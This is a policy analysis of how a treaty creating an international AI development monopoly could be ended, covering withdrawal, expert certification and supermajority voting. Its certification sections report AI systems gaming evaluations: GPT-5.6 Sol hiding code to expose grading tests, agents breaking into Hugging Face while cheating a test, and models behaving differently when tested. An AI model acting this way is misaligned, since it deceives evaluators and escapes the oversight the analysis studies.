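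That test is about whether governments would keep their promises, so a restriction could fail it even if AI were as dangerous as ever. Scher and colleagues recognise the same problem and expect that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

If a two-key procedure let governments end exclusivity only after experts certified that AI was safe, governments could not lawfully end a monopoly that had stopped working, except by leaving the treaty. The drafters could add a separate procedure for that case, requiring evidence of cheating and perhaps a larger majority. Without one, governments whose real concern was enforcement might press the experts to certify safety.

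### Leaving an AI agreement

Four of the five proposals let a government withdraw because of extraordinary events, a formula from arms control treaties. The fifth, Miotti's policy paper, has no withdrawal clause. The Montreal Protocol lets a party leave without giving such a reason. Miotti's draft treaty sets a notice period of six months, both MIRI-related drafts set twelve, and Finke recommends four.

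Finke chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had built a leading data centre. He imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up, and wants members to be able to respond before it finishes building. If no outside country could develop advanced AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The MIRI-related drafts make withdrawal much less useful to a government that has lost a vote on keeping the restrictions. During the notice period, a departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or disable them under supervision. After it left, other countries could still use force to stop it from developing superintelligence.

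Such barriers may encourage cheating. Finke warns that a government is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

They mention stronger measures that they did not adopt, including locks on new chips that would need continuing approval from several countries. With such locks, even if a treaty let a majority end exclusivity, a government that had voted no could keep the monopoly in place by withholding its approval. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require members to release the locks when a decision took effect, or require a chip design that no single country could block.

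## What an expert panel could certify about AI safety

An expert panel could certify that certain AI systems are safe, that many independent developers could build such systems safely, or that ending the monopoly is worth the remaining risk. A treaty would have to specify which of these findings is required to end the monopoly. Experts who were sure about a system they had tested might know very little about what other developers would do with the same methods.

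### What the certificate would claim

The safety of a particular system is mostly a technical matter. Experts can test the model, study how its developer trained it, and try to make it behave harmfully despite its safeguards. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept, since no tests can show that the risk is zero. If they set the limit at a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe per year, the experts could at least try to work out whether a system met it.

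A finding on whether many developers could build AI safely would be only partly technical. The experts would need to know whether the consortium's safety methods worked on other designs, and what they cost. Much would also depend on behaviour, such as whether competing companies would use a method that slowed them down, and whether inspectors would notice if they didn't. People who build AI have no special knowledge of this behaviour, so the panel would also need economists, security specialists and former inspectors.

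The number of developers matters even if all of them are equally careful. Suppose each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is then

one developer: 1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%

twenty developers: 1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%.

A system safe enough for a monopoly might therefore not be safe enough for an open market. The calculation leaves out the possibility that more developers would find faults a single one had missed.

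Whether to accept the remaining risk is a value judgement. Ending exclusivity might speed up medical research or reduce the power of the consortium's leading members, and people who agree about the risk can disagree about what those gains are worth. Experts can estimate the risks and benefits, but their training gives them no special authority to decide for everyone whether the benefits justify the risks.

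In the first of two approaches Finke considers, governments could ask an expert council for an overall forecast, such as the likelihood of human extinction over 25 years with and without the restrictions. This is close to what they want to know, but it includes a guess about developers' behaviour in a single number that nobody could check for decades.

Governments could list specific problems that researchers must solve before the monopoly ends, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. One candidate is proving that an AI system meets its safety requirements. Researchers would extract the algorithm that a neural network had learned and check it against requirements written as computer code. Other experts could verify the proof, but it would cover only the requirements that someone had managed to write down.

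### How the evidence compares with ozone

The ozone panels worked with quantities that people outside the chemical industry could check. Atmospheric scientists measured chlorine in the air and calculated how far it had to fall for the Antarctic ozone hole to close. Engineers could try a new solvent on a circuit board and see whether the board failed.

That evidence had gaps too, but measurements of the air could at least reveal some of them, as they did with the unexplained HFC-23.

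AI has no equivalent to atmospheric measurements of ozone-depleting chemicals, and no unit like the ozone-depleting potential for comparing the danger of one model with that of another. Accidents provide some evidence, but only after the harm has occurred. Unlike a chemical, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Mistakes would also be harder to correct. If a finding about substitutes had been too optimistic, governments could have granted exemptions, but they could not undo a wrong AI certificate once developers had acted on it.

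### How a scoring rule changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. One of its main measures is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. To measure it, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

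In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

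The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None; far outside the range the tasks can measure |

Suppose a treaty allowed a certificate only for systems with a time horizon below 40 hours, about one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass if the panel counted cheating as failure, but the same model with the same answers would not pass if the panel left the cheating out or counted it as success.

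How a panel should score cheating depends on the danger it is assessing. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how well a model does its assigned work. But a model that can find a way into the grading system has shown a real and possibly dangerous ability, and scoring this as failure makes the model look less capable, and so safer. A panel that wanted to know whether models follow instructions could report the cheating itself, without estimating a time horizon.

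METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. This was reasonable advice but would be a weak basis for a binding certificate, because anyone who disliked the conclusion could cite a number that seemed to contradict it.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, which suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. It also warned that if future models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection rather than become safer. METR thinks evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell the difference.

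### Later findings on Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show that even a threshold a company writes for itself can be hard to apply. Anthropic publishes reports on risks from its models, including the risk that they will speed up AI research. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that one of these reports did not adequately support its conclusion. The report cited a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

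METR was more positive about the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of the report understated how much the company's research was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

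The size of the speed-up depended on the measure. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Faster work on individual tasks does not speed up a whole research programme by the same amount. If a treaty referred only to "acceleration", governments could argue for either figure.

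The result also surprised specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If experts can be this wrong about one year, governments should put little trust in their 25-year forecasts.

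Experts may also have more material than they can read. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site in total. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. A certification panel would probably face the same problem, and might have to rely on the kind of AI it was assessing.

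### What outside evaluators have been able to see

Under exclusivity, the consortium would hold the frontier systems and the training data, and no rival developer could check its claims. The safety claims a panel could certify would therefore depend on the access the consortium gave it.

AI companies have been trying out this kind of access since September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in independent evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised outsiders "employee-like access" to his company. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that also calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

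Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-level access in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators start with less access and need approval to publish.

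In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

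| Evaluator | Company | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models and training data | OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak with |
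| METR | OpenAI | Model versions, logs and monitoring records from one training run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' inner workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Several researchers think OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones is harsher, but its parent organisation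 is suing OpenAI.

Apollo's terms show how such limits can affect a finding. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

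Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. An employee of a monopoly would have more to fear, because no other employer could offer the same work.

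Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work and runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models.

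### Secrecy and the certificate

An evaluator with full access may still be unable to show others why it reached its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the speed of AI research but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Redactions to METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, removed little that mattered to the conclusions.

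Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

The worry that safety evidence could serve as a roadmap for building advanced AI would be stronger under a monopoly, whose purpose is to keep everyone else from building it. The secrets would probably leak if the panel showed its full evidence to every government with a vote, but if it published only its conclusion, most governments would have to vote without seeing the evidence.

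The panel could not certify that many developers could work safely until those developers had the consortium's safety methods. Some of these methods might also help them build more powerful systems, so the consortium could refuse to share them until exclusivity ended. In that case, the panel could not certify that other developers were ready while exclusivity lasted.

All current arrangements are voluntary, and the companies chose their evaluators. An AI treaty could instead give the panel a legal right to choose its own investigators, interview any employee in private, and publish its conclusions. METR has already asked companies for private interviews and timely publication. The treaty would also need someone other than the consortium to rule on redactions.

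### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

Two international bodies of experts already report on AI. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The General Assembly appoints its members on the Secretary-General's recommendation. The 40 members come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). They serve three-year terms, independently of any government, institution or company, as The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* notes. Their task is to synthesize existing research without prescribing policy.

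The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. It covers seven areas, including the science of AI, jobs, security and human rights, and warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's abilities. A fuller report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Between annual reports, the panel can publish briefs on fast-moving subjects.

The journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN scientific panel, said it included only findings with broad scientific consensus. The other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). If governments had asked the panel in July 2026 to certify that frontier AI was safe, it would almost certainly have refused.

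Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. About 100 experts contribute to it, advised by a panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The report focuses on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. Its second full edition came out in February 2026 and warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use.

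Both bodies survey a field, as the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel does. Certification would require a body more like TEAP's methyl bromide committee, which examines a particular request and recommends how much of the chemical to allow. The UN panel could perhaps report in a brief whether experts agreed that a condition had been met. But a body that works from existing research cannot learn much about systems that their developer keeps secret. Governments would have to give the panel inspectors, access to the consortium and a rule for reaching a decision when its members disagreed.

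The panel's designers would also have to decide whether politicians could change its findings. Before the UN panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that independent experts write an annual report and that a council of 40 governments approve it, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. The same majority could rewrite the text, and any single government could add a footnote of dissent. Morse, Trager and Lall wanted governments to feel that the report was theirs, which is a sensible aim for a survey. If the panel were issuing a certificate, the same rule would let 27 governments change a negative finding to a positive one before the formal vote on exclusivity began.

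Morse and colleagues also wanted the experts to include every credible position on an issue. Like TEAP's practice of recording minority views, this suits a survey of positions better than a certificate.

### A narrow published test

A treaty could reduce the panel's discretion by setting out in advance exactly what it must find. The four claims that Apollo will check at OpenAI are a useful model:

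- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it in use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

With a short list like this, the consortium would know what evidence to produce, and governments would find it harder to keep adding requirements, as members of the International Whaling Commission did after their scientists had finished. The list would also protect the experts, because a panel member under pressure from a government could point to the published test and the result.

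People with a stake in the result would try to pass the test rather than make AI safe. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its purpose. The consortium would want its own systems to pass so that it could build more powerful ones, but it would lose its monopoly if the panel found that others could do the same work safely. It might therefore exaggerate both the safety of its systems and the difficulty of teaching its methods to anyone else.

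A fixed test can also go out of date within months. METR's coding tasks take people a day at most, so METR could not get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from them when it counted the model's cheating as success. If governments had written those tasks into a treaty, they would have had to amend it to replace them.

The treaty should set the claims and let the panel choose the tests. The panel could keep some tests secret until it had used them, then publish them with the results. Each certificate would name the systems it covered and expire after a set time, perhaps a year, unless the panel renewed it before governments voted. To stop the experts from requesting more tests indefinitely, the treaty could require the panel to answer by a fixed date and explain which claims remained unproven.

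Certification would work best for particular systems. Before certifying anything about developers outside the consortium, the panel could watch a few of them use the consortium's methods under licence for a year or two. Their mistakes would be better evidence than a forecast, although developers who knew the panel was watching would probably be more careful than those who came later.

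## What a binding supermajority vote would add and what it would cost

Requiring two-thirds of governments to approve the end of an AI monopoly would give them a chance to catch an expert panel's mistake before anyone acted on it. It would also let just over a third of them block a correct finding. Which effect matters more depends partly on what happens when a vote fails.

### What a failed vote leaves in place

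If the ozone parties fail to agree on an adjustment, the existing limit stays, and it is usually weaker than the proposed one, so the voting requirement can slow down ozone protection. The same requirement would slow down the opening of AI development, because a failed vote on ending the monopoly would keep the stricter rule, which bars developers outside the consortium.

Drafters could adopt an expiry rule, under which exclusivity ends on a fixed date unless two-thirds of governments agree to extend it. Under an approval rule, it would continue until two-thirds agreed to end it. The expiry rule would work much like the 1987 treaty's deeper CFC cut, which would have applied unless governments cancelled it.

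Suppose the consortium has 30 member governments and all of them vote. Two-thirds is 20, so 11 governments can block any motion.

| Governments that want exclusivity to end | Approval rule | Expiry rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | Continues | Continues |
| 11 to 19 | Continues | Ends |
| 20 or more | Ends | Ends |

The rules give different results only when neither side has two-thirds of the votes, which is likely if governments disagree about a new technology. The approval rule would let 11 cautious governments keep the monopoly when the other 19 wanted to end it, while the expiry rule would let 11 governments that wanted to develop their own AI end it when the other 19 thought this too dangerous.

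A double majority would let even smaller groups decide the outcome. If six of the 30 members had companies that could build frontier AI, and every motion needed a majority of those six as well as two-thirds of all members, three of the six could block any motion. They could preserve the monopoly under an approval rule or end it under an expiry rule. The expiry rule would be more dangerous if their companies were eager to return to the market.

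An end date would also affect how companies behaved before it arrived. Finke points out that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand. Governments might have to tighten the limits to compensate, and tighter limits would be harder to enforce. He also expects the renewal decision to attract organised lobbying.

Arms control treaties have had very different rules about when they end. According to Finke, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, let any signatory end the whole agreement with two years' notice after a minimum term. Japan eventually did so. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term and could be extended by no more than five years. The two governments extended it only days before its expiry in February 2021, and it has since lapsed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty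 began with a 25-year term, but its members made it permanent in 1995. An AI treaty with an expiry rule would need a cap on each extension, as New START had, or a single vote could make the monopoly permanent.

### The effect of requiring two approvals

Economists have studied what happens when a decision needs more than one approval. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, consider an organisation that must accept or reject projects, some good and some bad. Its reviewers all make mistakes, but each is more likely to approve a good project than a bad one. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, two reviewers must both approve a project. In a polyarchy, either can approve it alone. If each reviewer approves a given kind of project with probability p, the chances that the organisation accepts it are

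hierarchy: p²

polyarchy: 1 − (1 − p)².

If two reviewers each approve 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, a hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts 64 per cent of the good projects and 9 per cent of the bad ones. A polyarchy, which requires only one approval, accepts 96 per cent of the good projects and 51 per cent of the bad ones. Requiring both approvals therefore keeps out more bad projects but also rejects more good ones. A two-key procedure is a hierarchy, with the expert panel as one reviewer and governments as the other.

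Sah and Stiglitz decide whether a second approval is worth having by looking at the projects on which the two reviewers would disagree. The organisation should require both approvals if those projects would do more harm than good on average, and only one if they would do more good than harm. The second approval becomes more valuable as bad projects become more common or more damaging.

### An invented example

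The following percentages are invented to illustrate the trade-off between the two errors. "Release" means letting developers outside the consortium build frontier AI.

Suppose release is still unsafe. At each review, the panel wrongly certifies it as safe 10 per cent of the time, and governments approve 30 per cent of those wrong certificates. The chance of an unsafe release is

one review: 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%

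ten independent reviews: 1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%.

The calculation for ten reviews has the same form as Sah and Stiglitz's formula for several hierarchies, any one of which can accept a project. As the number of hierarchies grows, the probability that at least one accepts the project approaches 1, whether it is good or bad. Each new review likewise gives a bad proposal another chance to pass.

If governments merely followed the panel, the chance of an unsafe release would be 10 per cent at each review and 65 per cent over ten reviews.

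Now suppose release has become safe. The panel recognises this 80 per cent of the time, and governments approve 70 per cent of its correct certificates, so each review has a 56 per cent chance of leading to release. If release became safe just after a review, approval would take 1.8 reviews on average, or about seven years on a four-year cycle like the ozone treaty's.

| | Governments follow the panel | Governments judge for themselves |
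|---|---|---|
| Unsafe release, one review | 10% | 3% |
| Unsafe release, ten reviews | 65% | 26% |
| Safe release, one review | 80% | 56% |
| Average wait once release is safe | 5 years | 7 years |
| Monopoly still in place after three reviews | 0.8% | 8.5% |

In this example, a binding vote adds about two years to the average wait and cuts the long-run risk of an unsafe release by more than half. Holding reviews every year instead of every four years would shorten the wait to less than two years, but it would also give governments four times as many chances to make a mistake. Over forty years, the risk of an unsafe release would rise from 26 per cent to about 70 per cent.

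Sah and Stiglitz's test can show whether the extra safety is worth the delay. The vote changes the outcome only when the panel certifies release and governments refuse. This happens in 7 per cent of reviews if release is unsafe (0.10 × 0.70) and 24 per cent if it is safe (0.80 × 0.30). If release is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the vote is worth having when an unsafe release would do more than 3.4 times as much harm as waiting for the next review. If release is 90 per cent likely to be safe, that threshold rises to about 31 times.

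Anyone who believes that an unsafe release could kill a large share of humanity will think the vote easily passes this test. Someone who expects accidents on the scale of an industrial disaster, and large medical benefits from faster development, could reasonably conclude that the vote fails it.

### How large the majority should be

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) applies the same reasoning to votes. Suppose three governments vote independently, and each approves 80 per cent of safe releases and 30 per cent of unsafe ones. If two votes are enough, together they approve 90 per cent of safe releases and 22 per cent of unsafe ones. If the vote must be unanimous, the figures fall to 51 per cent and 3 per cent.

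The paper shows that a simple majority is best when voters are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one and the average project would do as much good as harm. A larger majority is best when the average project would do more harm than good and voters are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. The first condition probably holds for AI if the possible harm is very large. The second may not, since governments that distrust each other might be more likely to refuse a safe release than to approve an unsafe one. Large enough possible harm would still favour a supermajority, but the model gives no specific reason to set it at two-thirds.

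The model also assumes that the voters want the same thing and differ only in their judgement, but governments often want different things. One might vote against a safe release to protect a company or to get a concession on trade. A higher threshold makes each such government's vote harder to replace, so the government can ask for more in return, a drawback the model leaves out.

### When governments repeat the panel's mistakes

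The benefit of the vote in the invented example depends heavily on the optimistic assumption that governments would reject 70 per cent of wrong certificates. In the 1985 model, a reviewer learns only whether a colleague said yes or no, and then judges the project on other information. Governments in an AI treaty might have very little other information, because the consortium would keep most of its evidence secret, and many would simply trust the panel.

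If governments followed the panel half the time and judged for themselves the other half, they would approve 65 per cent of wrong certificates. The risk of an unsafe release would rise to 6.5 per cent per review and 49 per cent over ten reviews. Rerunning the panel's tests would not help much, since a model that had fooled the panel would probably fool anyone else who used them. Governments would need their own evaluators, with different methods and direct access to the consortium's systems. Most countries could not afford this alone, but several could share a team.

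Mistakes can also persist from one review to the next. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the panel's methods have a blind spot that makes it certify an unsafe release every time, and that otherwise it makes no mistakes. Following the panel would carry a 10 per cent risk of approving an unsafe release over ten reviews. If governments judged each certificate for themselves and approved 30 per cent of the wrong ones, they would still be 97 per cent likely to approve at least one of the ten if the blind spot existed. The vote would therefore reduce the total risk only from 10 to 9.7 per cent. To prevent this, the treaty could require that, after governments refuse a certificate, the panel show what has changed before it issues another.

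Some governments may also refuse at every review, as opponents of whaling have done at the International Whaling Commission. The seven-year average leaves this out, because it assumes that governments which refuse once might agree at the next review. If there were a 30 per cent chance that more than a third of governments would always refuse, there would be a 30 per cent chance that the monopoly would never end, however often the panel certified that release was safe.

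Adding a vote might also make the experts less careful. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, note that an organisation's structure influences the errors its members make, as well as how those errors combine. Panel members might certify a doubtful case and leave the hard decision to governments, which would have the final say. If this doubled the rate of wrong certificates to 20 per cent, the risk per review would double from 3 to 6 per cent.

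Finally, successive reviews of a proposal take longer than simultaneous ones, as the 1988 paper points out. Governments could save time by starting their own evaluations while the panel was still working. They would also be less likely to copy the panel's conclusion, because they would not yet know it.

### Whether the United States and China would accept being outvoted

The United States and China are the countries best able to ignore a vote. Their agreements in 2026 suggest they are willing to discuss AI risks but not to let other countries make decisions for them.

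In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and mention no joint decisions. The governments also differed on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement uses "AI", and its foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

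A treaty that let other countries decide who may build frontier AI would require much more of the United States and China than their planned incident channel, and even that channel will take work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support at present.

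The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued new limits on remote access to such chips, which China opposed. The two countries agree on a broad principle but disagree over access to the hardware that any AI treaty would have to control.

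Cooperation between the United States and China also depends on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, so a vote on ending a monopoly would probably fall to his successors.

There is some evidence that powerful countries will accept unwelcome limits if they are frightened enough. Finke argues that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept inspections they might otherwise have considered intrusive. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit their missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But neither could outvote the other in a two-member treaty, and the United States left in 2002 when it decided the limits were holding it back. A government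 can likewise consent in advance to a binding vote on AI and still intend to leave if it loses.

The two countries might also want different results. Finke cites an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If exclusivity ended while the United States was still restricting chip exports, American companies would return to the market with better hardware. China might therefore prefer to keep a monopoly it had a share in, or demand access to chips in exchange for its vote. The American government might be keen to end the monopoly if it feared losing its lead inside a shared project.

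Both would probably insist on a veto, and the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues would give them one. In the invented example, suppose each country would support a safe release nine times out of ten once the panel and two-thirds of governments had approved it. The chance of release would fall from 56 to 45 per cent per review, and the average wait would grow from about seven years to nine. The veto would do more harm if one of them decided never to agree.

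A milder rule would require the support of at least one of the two powers. On the same assumptions, this would stop a safe release only one time in a hundred. It would prevent smaller countries from outvoting both powers, but it would not stop a coalition led by one power from outvoting the other, which is probably what each fears most.

The United States and China might end up in different treaties. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, describes a possible outcome in which the United States and its allies form a treaty with light obligations, while China leads another that puts more weight on sharing AI's benefits. A vote in one group would not bind the other. Villalobos and Maas favour a single framework convention, which would start with broad duties and add details later in separate agreements called protocols. But such agreements can be slow. The Kyoto Protocol took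 effect 11 years after the UN climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. Governments that created a monopoly first and left the rules for ending it to a protocol could wait just as long.

### What governments could not take back

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can copy them without limit, so no vote can recall every copy.

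Anyone can already download models that exceed the limits several treaty proposals would set. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the 10^24 threshold in their draft and in the MAGIC proposal. A new treaty could restrict the training of later models, but it could not put these two back under anyone's exclusive control.

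Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it is harder to police. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would also have to control how people used it, which would require more invasive measures. Their draft allows groups of up to 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored data centres. If a dangerous model could run on that many chips, inspectors might never find it.

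If governments wrongly refuse a release, they can approve it at the next review, but they may have no way to reverse a release they wrongly approve. This is a strong reason to keep the monopoly in place when they disagree.

But delay can also do permanent harm. A treatment that arrives ten years late does nothing for patients who died waiting. The monopoly might also become harder to end the longer it lasted. Finke warns that a global AI project could become powerful relative to any one member state, and a consortium with far better AI than its members might be able to resist a vote to open the field.

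A strict default is therefore much easier to justify for publishing weights than for letting other developers train models. Inspectors can close a licensed data centre and cut off access to a model that runs only there. A treaty could treat training and publication as separate decisions and make publication harder to approve.

### One possible procedure

The design below combines these ideas. It assumes a consortium of 30 governments whose panel already has access to the evidence, with reviews every two years.

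| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Staged release | Five outside developers may train models under inspection. Later, any licensed developer may do so. Publishing weights is a third and separate stage. |
| Separate findings | Before each stage, the panel must find that outsiders can use the safety methods correctly, that inspectors can detect violations, and that they can stop a dangerous project in time. |
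| Vote | Six months after positive findings, two-thirds of governments must approve the next stage, including the United States or China. |
| Default | If the vote fails, the current stage continues. After three positive reviews in a row, the next stage begins unless two-thirds vote to delay it, for two years at most each time. |
| Emergency reversal | The head of the panel can suspend outside work for 30 days. A simple majority of governments can extend the suspension. |

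Staged release is meant to reveal problems while only a few developers are involved. However, engineers at the first five companies would learn the consortium's methods, and they would keep that knowledge even if their companies' licences were suspended. Some would change jobs or start new companies. By the time governments voted on the later stages, much of the knowledge they were deciding whether to release might already have spread.

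Separate findings would make it harder for governments to invent new conditions, but each finding is another chance to reject a safe release. If the panel recognises each of the three conditions 90 per cent of the time, it recognises all three about 73 per cent of the time. If governments approve 70 per cent of correct findings, each stage would take almost four years on average, and all three nearly twelve. The default would shorten this a little. Someone who thinks the monopoly itself is dangerous would find that a very long wait for a release that was safe from the start.

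As already described, either great power could lose the vote to a coalition led by the other, and they might refuse to join on those terms. Giving each a veto would probably bring them in, but either could then keep the monopoly in place indefinitely, and neither would be likely to accept a default that could override its veto.

The default stops a minority that always votes no from blocking the next stage, but it also weakens the vote when the panel is wrong, which is when governments would need it most. If the panel's errors were independent, it would wrongly give three positive findings in a row only once in a thousand times. But a panel that kept missing the same danger could do so every time. The next stage would then begin even if 19 of the 30 governments correctly judged it unsafe, because delaying it would take 20 votes.

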